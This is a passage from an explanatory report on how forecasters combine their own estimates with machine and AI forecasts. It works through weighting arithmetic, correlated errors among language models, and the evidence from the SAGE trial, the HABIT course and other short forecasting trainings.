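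Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of test with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the general public, showing them grades without any reports attached. Both groups used the grades in similar ways, so professional experience seems to make little difference to how people read them. Earlier research had found that people judge mismatched grades such as A5 less consistently when asked twice. Kelly and colleagues found that this result depended on how researchers scored inconsistency, and they consider the question open.

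In an older study, a follow-up to the army exercise, officers' number grades differed from the instructors' answers about half the time. Giving the officers a flow chart of simple questions didn't improve their grading. The eight steps are also a list of simple questions, so giving forecasters the list may not be enough to make them better at judging sources.

### Adding what the machine has missed

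In the next two steps, the forecaster looks for information the machine lacks, such as a new tax, a change in how an agency calculates its figures or a rescheduled election. The forecaster should write down each fact, its likely effect and how sure they are of it.

As in the advertising example, a weighted average includes only part of the effect of such a fact. Suppose a forecaster expects petrol to cost 115 shillings, including 3 shillings for a new import charge. The machine's forecast of 108 doesn't include the charge. With a weight of 0.61 on the machine, the combined forecast is 110.7. If the forecaster first adds the 3 shillings to the machine's forecast, making it 111, the combined forecast is 112.6. The unadjusted average therefore leaves out 1.8 of the 3 shillings.

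In their third experiment, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong steered people toward such adjustments and discouraged any averaging, so the result supports adjusting but not combining adjustment with averaging.

A forecaster using a language model first has to check whether its forecast already includes the fact. If the model's explanation mentions the import charge, adding another 3 shillings would count the charge twice. If the explanation doesn't mention it, the forecast may still reflect it, so the forecaster could add only part of the 3 shillings.

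### Writing down one's own forecast first

Forecasters who write down their own estimate before seeing the machine's forecast can return to it if that forecast turns out to be worthless. The programme can also use the initial estimate to measure how much weight they give the machine.

This step has a drawback. In *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel identify people's own opinions as a main obstacle to using other people's opinions well. They argue that people could do better by suspending their own judgment, and they studied this by asking participants to estimate the calories in foods from other people's estimates.

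People also treat their own estimates differently from other people's. In the experiment reported in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, participants averaged two estimates when both came from other people, but often ignored the other person's estimate when one was their own. They did this despite receiving identical feedback about the accuracy of past judgments.

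People may favour their own estimate because they know the reasons for it but few of the reasons for anyone else's, as *Seeking advice* describes. They may also believe they are better at estimating. The experiment on combining estimates tested both explanations and found that neither adequately explained the behaviour. A course might therefore do better to change how forecasters combine estimates than to try to correct their beliefs. For example, they could write down their own forecast and later combine it with the machine's as if both came from strangers. This could plausibly keep the benefits of an independent forecast, but it needs testing.

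### Averaging or choosing

Many people look for the best source and follow it because averaging seems to mix a good forecast with a bad one. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, traced this to the common but mistaken belief that the average of two estimates will be only as accurate as the average judge.

Averaging two forecasts gives a smaller error than the forecasters' average error when the truth lies between the forecasts, which Larrick and Soll call bracketing, and the same error otherwise. Suppose one forecaster says 100 and another says 120, so their average forecast is 110. If the truth is 112, they miss by 12 and 8, or 10 on average, while their average forecast misses by only 2. If the truth is 125, they miss by 25 and 5, or 15 on average, and their average forecast also misses by 15. Over many questions, even occasional bracketing makes averaging more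 accurate than the average forecaster.

Yaniv (2012) describes an estimate as the sum of the truth, a random error and a constant bias. Averaging shrinks the random errors because some are too high and others too low. If everyone has the same bias, the average has it too. Soll therefore advises looking for people with different information and training, in Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*

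Soll also says that going from one person to two improves accuracy as much as going from 10 to 50. The second person helps even more than that if the errors are unrelated and typically 10 shillings each, cutting the typical error by 2.9 shillings, compared with 1.7 for going from 10 people to 50. A forecaster working alone gets most of the benefit by consulting one good source.

In a 2004 forecasting contest, only 16% of players scored better than the average group of five, and only 5% better than the average group of ten, according to *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*. A forecaster who followed one player instead of averaging ten would have had to pick someone in the top 5% in advance to do better. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* (2016) notes that averages typically beat even a person with a very good record. It also describes a smaller gain from averaging two guesses by the same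 person, which a forecaster can use when no other source is available.

Choosing one source is better than averaging when that source is much more accurate and the forecaster knows which one it is. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* describes a model by Soll and Larrick that compares the two strategies. In the model, the better strategy depends on how much the sources differ in accuracy, how likely the person is to notice the difference and how much information the sources share.

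A simple calculation shows where the limit lies. Let the better source have a typical error of 1 and the worse one k, with a correlation of r between their errors and no bias in either. The plain average has a squared error of (1 + k² + 2rk)/4. This is less than 1, the squared error of the better source, as long as k is below √(r² + 3) − r:

| Correlation between the errors | Averaging wins if the worse source's error is less than |
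|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 times the better one's |
| 0.5 | 1.30 times |
| 0.7 | 1.17 times |
| 0.9 | 1.05 times |

On ForecastBench, the typical error of ordinary people was about 1.19 times that of the best AI system. If the correlation between their errors and the system's is 0.5, people should average their forecasts with the system's rather than copy it. If the correlation is 0.7, copying is very slightly better. The two-source formula shows that some weight between equal averaging and copying would do at least as well as either.

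The table also assumes that the forecaster always knows which source is better. If the two sources' errors are unrelated, someone who identifies the better source only three times in four should average the two, however unequal they are. A course can therefore teach forecasters to use a plain average unless the record clearly supports a different weight. Estimated weights become less reliable as the number of sources grows, because there is limited data for judging each source's accuracy. This is less of a problem with just one person and one machine.

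Explaining all this probably won't be enough. Participants in *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds?* already rated larger groups as more accurate than smaller ones. In *Lay statistics and advice taking*, Fernandez Duque (2019) asked 172 people to guess ages from photographs and then revise their guesses after seeing advice. Many didn't understand why averaging helps, and those who understood it better were no more sensitive to whether the advice came from one person or three. This is only a conference poster about a simple task, but it suggests that forecasters need practice combining numbers as well as an explanation.

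### Counting shared information once

Forecasters with access to several AI systems can easily mistake agreement between two of them for independent confirmation. The systems may have used the same articles, copied the same market price or been trained on much the same text.

Suppose a forecaster's own errors have a variance of 100, which means a typical error of 10 shillings. Two machines each have a variance of 64, or a typical error of 8. If the machines' errors were independent, their average would have a variance of 64/2 = 32. With a correlation of 0.9, the variance is

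(64 + 64 + 2 × 0.9 × 64)/4 = 60.8

Adding the second machine reduces the variance only from 64 to 60.8. If the forecaster's errors are unrelated to the machines', the correct weight on the forecaster's own view is 60.8/(100 + 60.8) = 0.38. A forecaster who assumes that the machines are independent calculates a weight of 32/(100 + 32) = 0.24. That forecaster will answer 106 instead of 108 if their own forecast is 120 and the machines' average is 101.

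| What the forecaster does | Weight on own view | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Uses one machine | 0.39 | 6.25 |
| Uses both and allows for the correlation | 0.38 | 6.15 |
| Uses both and assumes independence | 0.24 | 6.39 |

Someone who consults a second machine and treats it as independent does slightly worse than someone who never looked at it. The bigger problem is overconfidence. The forecaster in the last row would expect a typical error of 4.9 shillings when it is actually 6.4, and so would give price ranges that are much too narrow.

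A plain average of all three forecasts works well here. It gives one's own view a weight of 0.33, and its typical error is 6.18. It works badly when there are many near-copies. With ten such machines, one's own view gets a weight of only 0.09 in a plain average of eleven forecasts, and the typical error rises to 7.0. The forecaster should first average the ten machines and then treat the result as one source, which lowers the error to about 6.1 with the best weight.

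### Do AI forecasters err together?

The correlation of 0.9 is invented, but real AI forecasters also make similar errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for probabilities on 568 settled yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The models came from different companies, yet the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Spiro estimates that the three together are worth about 1.3 independent models. The usual formula gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2.

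Some of this correlation comes from how errors are calculated rather than from how the models work. Spiro subtracts the outcome, 1 or 0, from the forecast, so two forecasters who say 50% on every question would have a correlation of exactly 1, even if they had never seen the same information. The study compares the 0.77 with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but it doesn't calculate the human figure for these questions, so the gap could be much smaller. The full 0.77 is still the right number for choosing weights, because averaging can't cancel shared errors, even unavoidable ones.

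A shared bias is clearer evidence that the models err together. All three overestimated the chance of "yes" by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. Averaging their forecasts would leave most of this bias in place, but a forecaster who knew about it could subtract it. The size of the bias may differ for newer models and for models that can search the news, which these three could not do.

Asking a different model for a second opinion may still be better than asking the same one again. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three models answer 202 questions, read each other's forecasts and reasoning, and answer again. When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5 worked together with the same information, their log loss, a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes, fell from 0.501 to 0.481 (lower is better). Groups made up of three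 copies of one model did not improve. The mixed group's gain had a p-value of 0.017, but this was one of four comparisons and the researchers didn't correct for that, so the gain needs confirming.

AI errors can also resemble the forecaster's own. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The human and AI errors had a correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench questions and 0.22 on predictions of social-science experiments. The higher figure is suspect because the human forecasts had an average squared error of 0.514, about twice the error from always forecasting 50%.

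Byun and Wilder also tried different prompts to make the models' errors more independent. Telling the model to argue against the obvious answer reduced the ForecastBench correlation to 0.50, but the squared error of their combined forecast only fell from 0.154 to 0.153. Across all the prompts and both sets of questions, only one combination produced a negative correlation. Asking a chatbot to disagree is therefore not a dependable way to get an independent opinion.

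Their mathematical results show why this matters to someone who doesn't know how good a machine is. If the machine has at least some skill and its errors tend to be opposite to the person's, giving its forecast some small weight is certain to improve accuracy on average. If their errors tend to go the same way, such a weight exists only when the machine is skilled enough, or the person's own forecast poor enough, to make up for the shared errors.

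### Have these errors spread to human crowds?

If many forecasters consult the same few models, their errors could become more alike, and a crowd's average would lose some of its advantage. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. For each question, he compared the crowd's forecasts from before 1 November 2022 and after 1 February 2023 to see whether they had moved toward the language models' answers.

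The crowd had moved in that direction (a correlation of 0.20), but it had also moved toward what eventually happened. After allowing for this, Spiro found that the crowd moved 2.3% of the way toward the models' forecasts, with a 95% interval from −2.7% to 7.3%. The study did not detect any spread of AI errors to the crowd, but it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect the size of its estimate, so it can't rule one out.

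The design also makes an effect hard to find. The forecasts came from models that didn't exist in February 2023, so people who copied the original ChatGPT would have copied different numbers. Few forecasters may have used ChatGPT in its first few months. The result is weak evidence about crowds in 2026, when AI forecasts are far better and much more widely used.

Spiro also compared human and AI biases by topic. Before ChatGPT, the two had a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. On technology questions, both people and models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25 points. The models may have learned these biases from human writing, but five topics and only 16 technology questions from that period are weak evidence at best. If they did, a model that agrees with a forecaster may do so only because it shares the forecaster's bias.

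### What people do with two AI recommendations

In Liu and Sinchaisri's city-management experiment, when participants saw two AI recommendations at once, they gave a weight of 0.37 to the organisation's AI system, 0.28 to the personal AI assistant and 0.35 to their own first forecast. When they saw only one recommendation, they gave the organisation's system 0.65 or the personal assistant 0.55, leaving 0.35 and 0.45 respectively for their own forecast.

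A second AI recommendation therefore reduced the weight people put on their own forecasts little or not at all. This is roughly right if the two machines' forecasts are highly correlated. In the example above, adding the second machine lowers the right weight on one's own view only from 0.39 to 0.38, but it would lower it to 0.24 if the machines were independent. The result doesn't show that participants understood correlation, because the estimates are imprecise, the tasks differed between rounds, and people who always give their own forecast about a third of the weight would produce the same result.

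A later part of the experiment tested how well people use bracketing. In some rounds, the researchers set the organisation's recommendation exactly as far above the truth as the personal assistant's was below it, or the reverse. Averaging the two would have given the exact answer, but participants still missed by 24.9 units on average. In comparable rounds without this symmetry, the average of the two recommendations missed by 25.0 and participants missed by 30.3. In both kinds of round, participants would have done better to average the recommendations and leave out their own forecasts. They could not have known this, because only the researchers knew the truth when they set the recommendations.

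### When a source changes

Forecasters can also count the same information twice when a forecast stays open for weeks. Suppose a forecaster's own estimate is 40%, the machine's forecast is 60%, and each deserves half the weight. The forecaster answers 50%. The next day they see the same 60% again and move halfway towards it, from 50% to 55%. A third look takes them to 57.5%. The machine's weight has grown from 0.5 to 0.875 without any new information.

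To avoid this, forecasters should keep their own view, the machine's latest forecast and the weight as three separate numbers. They revise their own view when news arrives and replace the machine's forecast when it changes. They then recalculate the answer from all three numbers instead of adjusting their previous answer.

They also need to check whether their earlier adjustments still apply. If they added 3 shillings for an import charge and the price series now includes the charge, they need to remove the adjustment.

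The forecaster should change the weight when the developer replaces the model. The new version has no record yet, and it may use different sources or now copy market prices, so the forecaster should return to the first step and check its inputs.

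## The 30-minute training tested in SAGE

SAGE's designers taught some of these skills in a course of about half an hour and used random assignment to test whether it made forecasters more accurate. The test was part of a larger trial to find out whether people forecast better when they can see a machine forecast. USC Viterbi's *It's Not Magic, It's Science* (2020) reports that the team received a four-year, multimillion-dollar grant from IARPA in 2017. An earlier IARPA project had gathered predictions from crowds of people, and SAGE added information from machine learning methods.

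### The 2019 trial

The trial ran from April to November 2019 and had 398 questions, which stayed open for 87 days on average. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the 547 users earned $20 a week for making at least five forecasts, three of which had to update earlier ones if possible. The most accurate could also win prizes of $50 to $200. A recruitment firm chose people who had taken part in long studies before, and during the season it removed users whose written reasons were poor.

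The team randomly assigned users to three groups:

- The chart group (190 users) saw past data and relevant news articles.
- The forecast group (158 users) also saw a machine forecast from an ARIMA model.
- The adjustable group (199 users) could also switch to another model, change how much past data it used, or set the centre and spread of the forecast themselves.

The groups saw different pages only for the 177 questions with suitable data. On the other 221, nobody had a chart or an ARIMA forecast. The competition's organisers also ran a separate control with 538 workers from the same pool, who used a different platform and never saw charts or machine forecasts.

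### Whether seeing the machine forecast helped

Some questions are much harder than others, so Benjamin and colleagues standardised the Brier scores. For each question and day, they subtracted the average score and divided by the standard deviation. A score of −0.5 is half a standard deviation better than average on that question. The last column of the table gives the score that the best quarter of each group reached or beat.

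| Group | Mean | Median | Best quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate control | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Chart | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Forecast | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| Adjustable | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

On average, the forecast group did only 0.012 better than the chart group. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.03 between groups of this size, even if users' long-run averages had a standard deviation of only 0.3. The separate control group had the best mean and median, although its users saw the least information. It used a different platform, so this doesn't show that charts do harm, but there is also no evidence here that they helped the average user.

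The best quarter of the forecast group did better than the best quarter of the control group. The advantage was largest on questions with a chart, where skilled forecasters scored −0.618 with a machine forecast, against −0.545 in the control group. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that access to machine forecasts helps skilled forecasters but not average ones.

This conclusion is plausible, but the table alone is weak evidence for it. Scores varied more in the forecast group than in any other group, with a standard deviation of 1.14 against 0.99 in the chart group. A wider spread around a similar average makes the best quarter better and the worst quarter worse, even if skill doesn't determine who gains. For example, some users may have copied good machine forecasts and others bad ones. Abeliuk and colleagues provide better evidence, having found that skilled users in 2018 gave the machine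 more weight, particularly when it was helpful.

The adjustable group was meant to test whether people accept an algorithm more readily when they can change it. Its members hardly ever used the controls, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of using them. The group had the best mean of the three, but it did poorly on questions with charts, the only ones that had the controls. Its advantage must therefore have come from questions on which all three groups saw the same kind of page. This suggests that the groups' members differed, which is a reason not to read much into gaps of 0.05 or less elsewhere in the table.

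### The 2018 season

Beger and Ward had found a less favourable result in data from the previous year. They analysed 48,931 forecasts on 156 questions, 49 of which had a machine forecast. In their regressions, seeing a chart improved people's scores and seeing a machine forecast worsened them, but both effects were tiny. Together, the variables describing the forecasters and what they saw explained about 1% of the variation in scores.

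The design had also broken down during the season. The team had planned to compare people who saw nothing extra, a chart, or a chart and a machine forecast. When too few volunteers took part, it brought in paid workers but put none of them in the chart-only group. These are the average Brier scores (lower is better):

| Forecasters | Questions without data | Questions with a machine forecast |
|---|---|---|
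| Paid, saw neither | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Paid, saw chart and forecast | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Volunteers, saw neither | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Volunteers, saw chart only | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Volunteers, saw chart and forecast | 0.38 | 0.32 |

Comparing the volunteer groups is a poor way to measure the effect of the machine forecast, because their scores also differed on questions without data. The two groups of paid workers can be compared more reliably, since they did equally well on those questions. On questions with a machine forecast, the paid workers who saw it scored 0.01 better, so seeing a machine forecast in 2018 seems to have made almost no difference.

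One reason may be that people paid little attention to it. Beger and Ward picked ten questions on which the machine had done better than every group of people, with scores about 55% better than the average across groups. Moving toward these forecasts should have helped people do very well, but volunteers who saw them scored 24% worse than average, while volunteers who saw only the chart scored 4% better. Paid workers scored 25% worse than average with the forecast and 23% worse without it. The comparison is rough because only 40 volunteers saw the forecasts and 20 saw only the chart. It also doesn't prove under-reliance, because nobody could have known in advance that these would be the machine's ten best questions.

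### How accurate SAGE's models were

In 2019, the models were about as accurate as the people. Benjamin and colleagues compared them on 153 questions for which every model had a forecast. The ARIMA model and a newer model, which averaged ARIMA with exponential smoothing, both beat the average human forecast but were slightly less accurate than the chart group's forecasts when combined by the best method.

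This doesn't necessarily mean that the models had improved since 2018. That season, they were far behind the chart-only volunteers but level with the paid workers. The 2019 trial used only paid workers, so the models were compared with weaker forecasters.

In 2019, the machine forecasts were at least as accurate as the average SAGE user's, so an average user without special information should have moved at least halfway toward them. The 2018 volunteers gave the machine forecasts a weight of only about 0.14, where 0.5 means moving halfway. If the paid workers in 2019 did the same, they relied on the forecasts far too little, but the 2019 results don't include the weight they gave them.

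The models and the people also did well on different questions. The correlation between the newer model's scores and those of the best human combination was only 0.3, so a forecaster who knew when to follow the machine could have gained a lot. In 2018 the machine had looked strong on counts that people can't easily compile. On two questions about killings by Boko Haram, for instance, it scored 0.36, while paid workers scored 0.50 and volunteers 0.65. It was much worse than people on food prices. But when Benjamin and colleagues tested many features of the questions and the data in 2019, with more questions to work from, they found none that clearly separated the questions the machine did well on from those people did well on.

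Near the end of the trial, the researchers trained a program to flag machine forecasts that were clearly worse than spreading the probability evenly over the answers. Given one such forecast and one acceptable one, it picked out the bad one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For picking out forecasts that would beat the best combination of human forecasts, the figure was 60%. Since a program with months of results to learn from did only this well, half an hour of training was unlikely to make users highly selective.

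Bad data was a more promising target for teaching. It caused most of the very poor machine forecasts, partly because some agencies revise their past figures. Beger and Ward describe a 2018 question about how much crude oil Iraq would produce that May. OPEC's monthly reports would settle the question, but software can't easily read them, so SAGE used a substitute source whose figures put Iraq's production in the wrong answer band. A forecaster who compared the chart with the latest OPEC report would have had a good reason to ignore the machine forecast.

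### The HABIT course

The team's course, HABIT, used a cartoon story to teach probability, how the machine models worked, and how to combine their forecasts with one's own knowledge. Earlier courses for tournament forecasters, such as CHAMPS KNOW, had concentrated on estimating probabilities. Benjamin and colleagues expected that briefly explaining each model, and the dangers of trusting models too little or too much, would help users decide whether to accept a machine forecast.

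Users took the course once, in their second active week, and could return to it later from a menu. The team randomly assigned other users to read popular articles about forecasting that contained no advice on becoming more accurate. This is a better comparison than giving those users nothing to do, because both groups spent time thinking about forecasting. The team tried an animated version of the course and one with static pages.

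After the course, trained users were more accurate on average than those who had read the articles, by 0.56 standard deviations (d = 0.56). If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen trained user would be more accurate than a randomly chosen untrained one about 65% of the time.

That is a large effect for half an hour of training. Assuming groups of equal size, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.27 between training and accuracy. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) lists correlations of 0.28 and 0.30 between accuracy and two tests of numerical reasoning in the same season. Taking the course would have affected accuracy about as much as a sizeable difference in numerical ability. The figure may be right, but the result needs to be replicated before a programme counts on a gain of that size.

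### How firm the accuracy result is

Random assignment is the main reason to believe the result. The team also compared the groups' accuracy before the course to check whether the trained users were already better. That check covers only about a week and users had to make only five forecasts in that time, so it could miss a moderate difference in skill.

Benjamin and colleagues don't report group sizes or a margin of error for the 0.56. The test comparing the two formats, t(410) = 3.55, implies 412 people if each person was counted once. If all 412 were among the 547 users, at most 135 users could have read the articles. With groups of 412 and 135, the 95% interval around 0.56 would run from about 0.36 to 0.76, well above zero.

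People who leave could distort the comparison. If the course bored less careful users and they quit, the trained group would look better even if no one had learned anything. The comparison could also be distorted if the recruitment firm removed more weak users from one group than from the other. The paper doesn't include a table showing how many people started and finished in each group, which would settle this.

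The animated course improved accuracy more than the static one. If the two groups were equal in size, the t value corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations, more than half the training's overall effect. The animated course would then have improved accuracy by about 0.7 standard deviations and the static one by about 0.4. This result is less certain than the main one because the paper describes random assignment to the course or the articles, but not how users got one format or the other.

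Users of the animated course also made slightly more forecasts per question (d = 0.20) and tried about 5% more questions (d = 0.23). Updating more often can itself improve a score, because SAGE carried each forecast forward until the user changed it, so frequent updaters' scores suffered less when the news changed. In earlier tournament data collected by Atanasov and Himmelstein, the correlation between frequent updating and accuracy was between 0.32 and 0.49. Even if that relationship were entirely causal, a difference of 0.20 in updating would improve accuracy by no more than 0.1 standard deviations, so most of the advantage of 0.35 must have another source.

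The paper misprints a statistic for one of the two activity results. It gives t(342) = 1.98 for both, with p = .049 for forecasts per question and p = .018 for the number of questions tried, but a t of 1.98 gives p = .049. With equal groups, a difference of 0.23 standard deviations would give a t of about 2.1 and a p of about .03. The version that Benjamin and colleagues published in *AI Magazine* has the same error. The misprint doesn't affect the accuracy result, but both activity differences are close enough to the usual threshold of .05 that they could be due to chance.

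More seriously, these activity figures compare the two formats with each other. The team wanted to know whether trained users worked harder than untrained ones, but the paper gives no figures for that comparison, so part of the 0.56 could reflect extra effort by trained users.

### Whether users relied on the machine any better

The course was meant to keep forecasters from trusting machine forecasts too little or too much. But the trial measured only accuracy and activity, which don't show how much weight forecasters gave the machine forecasts, because accuracy can improve even if they use those forecasts as badly as before.

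Suppose a user forecasts prices with a typical error of 12 shillings, the machine's typical error is 10, and the errors are unrelated. The user gives the machine a weight of 0.2, although the best weight is 0.59, and their final forecasts have a typical error of 9.8 shillings. A course then reduces the user's own typical error to 10, but they still give the machine a weight of 0.2. Their final error falls to 8.2, a 16% improvement, yet they still rely on the machine much too little, since the best weight is now 0.5.

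HABIT could easily have worked this way, because it also taught general probability skills. A user who learned to start from base rates would better predict whether Pakistan will take part in a military attack, even without a machine forecast.

Users made most of the forecasts in the trial without being able to see an ARIMA forecast. Only 177 of the 398 questions had one, and the chart group never saw it. The forecast and adjustable groups made 66% of all the forecasts in SAGE. If users spread their forecasts evenly over the questions, they could see an ARIMA forecast in only 0.66 × 0.44, or 29%, of cases. If better reliance on ARIMA forecasts explained the whole gain from training, the improvement in those cases would have to be more than three times the average. General forecasting skill is a simpler explanation for most of the gain.

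The course may also have improved reliance. But a lesson that simply raised everyone's trust in the automated forecasts would have improved accuracy on average and reduced it on questions like the one about Iraqi oil. An overall accuracy score would combine the two effects.

### The earlier training report

For more details of the training, Benjamin and colleagues refer readers to a conference report by Regina Joseph and Pavel Atanasov, *Predictive Training and Accuracy* (2019). The report must rest mostly or entirely on data from before the 2019 trial, probably from the 2018 season. The trial ran from April to November, but according to EasyChair's *CI 2019*, submissions to the conference were due on 15 February 2019 and the conference took place on 13 and 14 June.

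Forecasters in the competition could choose whether to review training materials. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein's summary, those who completed the training were more accurate than those who did not (d = 0.42). Careful people are more likely to finish an optional course, so part of this gap could have existed without the training. Joseph and Atanasov used further analyses and experimental data to separate the two explanations, and concluded that the training was the main cause and self-selection a smaller one.

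If so, the effect of the training in that sample was somewhat below 0.42, because self-selection accounts for some of the gap. This supports the claim that the training improves accuracy, but suggests a smaller gain than 0.56. The evidence isn't independent, since Atanasov is an author of all three publications and Joseph of two. Like the 2019 result, this evidence concerns accuracy, not reliance.

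The 0.56 may come from the 2018 season, even though the paper presents it among the 2019 results. Better reliance would then be an even less likely explanation, because people could see a machine forecast in only 21% of cases in the 2018 data that Beger and Ward analysed.

The question matters in practice because this line of training has continued. Regina Joseph developed the training system for INFER, the US government's forecasting platform, in 2022, according to her NECE speaker profile.

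### What a reanalysis could show

The team placed the data from the 2019 trial in a public archive, the Harvard Dataverse. Benjamin and colleagues list its contents as the models' output and the users' forecasts, activity and scores, but don't mention a record of who took the course and who read the articles. Anyone reanalysing the trial would first need to get that record from the archive or the team.

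The chart group is a useful comparison because its trained users learned about machine forecasts but never saw one. Any gain they made on the 177 questions with an ARIMA forecast must therefore have come from general skill or effort. Trained users in the other two groups could gain in the same ways and also by using the machine forecasts better. Suppose training improved scores on these questions by 0.45 standard deviations in the chart group and by 0.65 in the other two. The 0.20 difference would estimate how much the course improved people's use of the machine forecasts. On the 221 questions without an ARIMA forecast, the difference should be close to zero. If it were also 0.20 there, the groups probably differed for some other reason.

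The trial is small for this purpose. If 412 users took the course and 135 read the articles, spread evenly across the three groups, the estimate of the extra gain would have a standard error of about 0.21. The extra gain would then have to be at least 0.58 or so for the analysis to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is as large as the whole reported effect of the course. Splitting the users equally between course and articles would have lowered that minimum only to about 0.50. A null result would therefore not rule out that the course improved reliance by a useful amount.

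Someone reanalyzing the data could also use the method of Abeliuk and colleagues to estimate how much weight users gave the machine forecast. They would need to compare trained users with trained members of the chart group, and untrained users with untrained members, because the course may have changed what people would have forecast on their own. If the weight were 0.30 for trained users and 0.15 for untrained users, the course would have raised average trust.

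To test whether the training also made reliance more selective, a reanalysis would have to sort the questions by how much trust the machine forecasts warranted, given only what users could have known at the time. The best candidates for low-trust questions are those with stale or wrong data in the chart. Successful training would have led users to give more weight to sound forecasts and less to the forecasts on these questions. If the weight had risen equally on both, the training would have reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance.

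## What other short trainings have changed

SAGE's half-hour course made forecasters more accurate, but the trial didn't measure how they used the machine's forecasts. In other tests of short trainings, some researchers taught people to estimate probabilities and measured their accuracy. Some tried to improve calibration, which is how well people's stated certainty matches how often they are right. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 80% to each of a hundred events, about 80 of them happen. Others taught people about the machine and measured whether they followed its advice.

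When a lesson reduces over-reliance, it is worth checking whether under-reliance rose to match.

### Probability training

CHAMPS KNOW is the best-tested short course for forecasters. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports tests of it in four tournaments between 2011 and 2015, each lasting about nine months. Each year, forecasters chose which questions to answer from a set of 100 to 150 on politics and economics, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned people to the course or to a control group.

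The course took less than an hour. It taught people to start from the base rate in a comparison class, a group of similar past events. It also covered how to adjust a forecast when news arrives, why averaging independent estimates helps, the strengths and limits of statistical models, and common biases. In the third year the researchers added lessons on political analysis, such as working out what the most powerful people involved want.

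| Year | Trained forecasters | Control group | Improvement in Brier score | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119 | 152 | 10% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 205 | 194 | 12% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 97 | 116 | 6% | 0.29 |
| 4 | 131 | 102 | 7% | 0.28 |

The last column shows the gap between the groups divided by the typical spread of people's scores. In the first year, a separate course on thinking through scenarios worked about as well, with a gain of 11%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 6 to 11%, but the main text gives 12% for the second year. The text also appears to swap the two groups' average scores for the fourth year, since the printed figures put the control group ahead.

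A 10% gain would lower a Brier score of 0.40 to 0.36. HABIT's reported gain of 0.56 standard deviations is near the top of the range in the table. The four-year average of about 0.4 is a safer expectation for a course of this length.

The benefit lasted for a whole season. Trained forecasters were ahead at the start and end of each tournament, on the kind of question used in forecasting programmes. Longer hours don't explain the benefit. In the fourth year, trained forecasters reported working 3.7 hours a week and the control group 4.1, a difference that was not significant. But the analysis left out anyone who had tried 30 questions or fewer, so we can't tell from it how the course affects people who soon lose interest.

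In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which lessons they had used. Forecasts that people explained with a comparison class had better scores, while the political lessons made no clear difference. People chose the boxes themselves, so better forecasters may simply have used comparison classes more often. Chang and colleagues measured accuracy but not how much weight people gave a statistical model, so their results do not show whether a change in reliance contributed to the gain.

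### Why trained forecasters made smaller updates

In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues later analysed the same tournaments to see what the training had changed. When trained forecasters revised a probability, they moved it by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 22 for untrained forecasters. The researchers estimate that smaller updates accounted for 29% of the training's effect on accuracy (95% interval: 9% to 55%). They estimate that more frequent updates accounted for another 17%, but the interval for that estimate includes zero.

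The researchers assigned the training at random, but forecasters chose the size of their own updates. The 29% figure is therefore right only if nothing else affected both update size and accuracy, and the quality of the first forecast probably did. Suppose similar events have happened 10% of the time, and a trained forecaster moves from 12% to 5% while an untrained one moves from 40% to 5%. The trained forecaster's update is smaller, at 7 points rather than 35, because their first forecast was better. A rule to move only 7 points would have left the untrained forecaster at 33%.

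Atanasov and colleagues simulated the effect of shrinking everyone's updates. This made people's last forecasts up to 4% worse, and 65% of people would have scored better with larger updates. The researchers therefore warn against simply advising forecasters to make small updates.

Teaching people to copy the weight good forecasters give a machine could fail in the same way. An excellent forecaster may give the machine little weight because their own view is accurate. A weaker forecaster who copies that weight will rely on the machine too little.

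The finding also doesn't apply to adjusting a machine's forecast. Atanasov and colleagues contrast it with earlier research on company experts who adjusted a model's forecasts. The experts' small changes made the forecasts worse, while their larger changes improved them.

### Calibration training

Forecasters who overrate their own accuracy will give a machine too little weight, even if they combine the two forecasts sensibly. In the earlier example, where the typical errors were 10 shillings for the forecaster and 8 for the machine, the machine deserved a weight of 0.61. If the forecaster believes their own typical error is only 6, the formula gives the machine a weight of 36/100 = 0.36. Better calibration would correct this. But if training leaves the forecaster believing their typical error is 14, the weight rises to 0.75 and they rely on the machine too much.

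In *Automated calibration training for forecasters*, Stone, Luu and colleagues (2023) compared people who received automated feedback on their own performance with an untrained control group. People predicted the results of baseball games in the first experiment and whether players would go bust in a modified version of blackjack in the second. Trained people became less confident, and in the blackjack experiment this reduced their overconfidence and improved their calibration. Blackjack is the more controlled task, so the evidence is weaker for forecasts of real events.

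Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) followed people for longer in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*. In their study, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the training, which took under 30 minutes, modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and accuracy. The researchers call the study exploratory. They compared students who were similar on measured traits, so the groups may still have differed in other ways.

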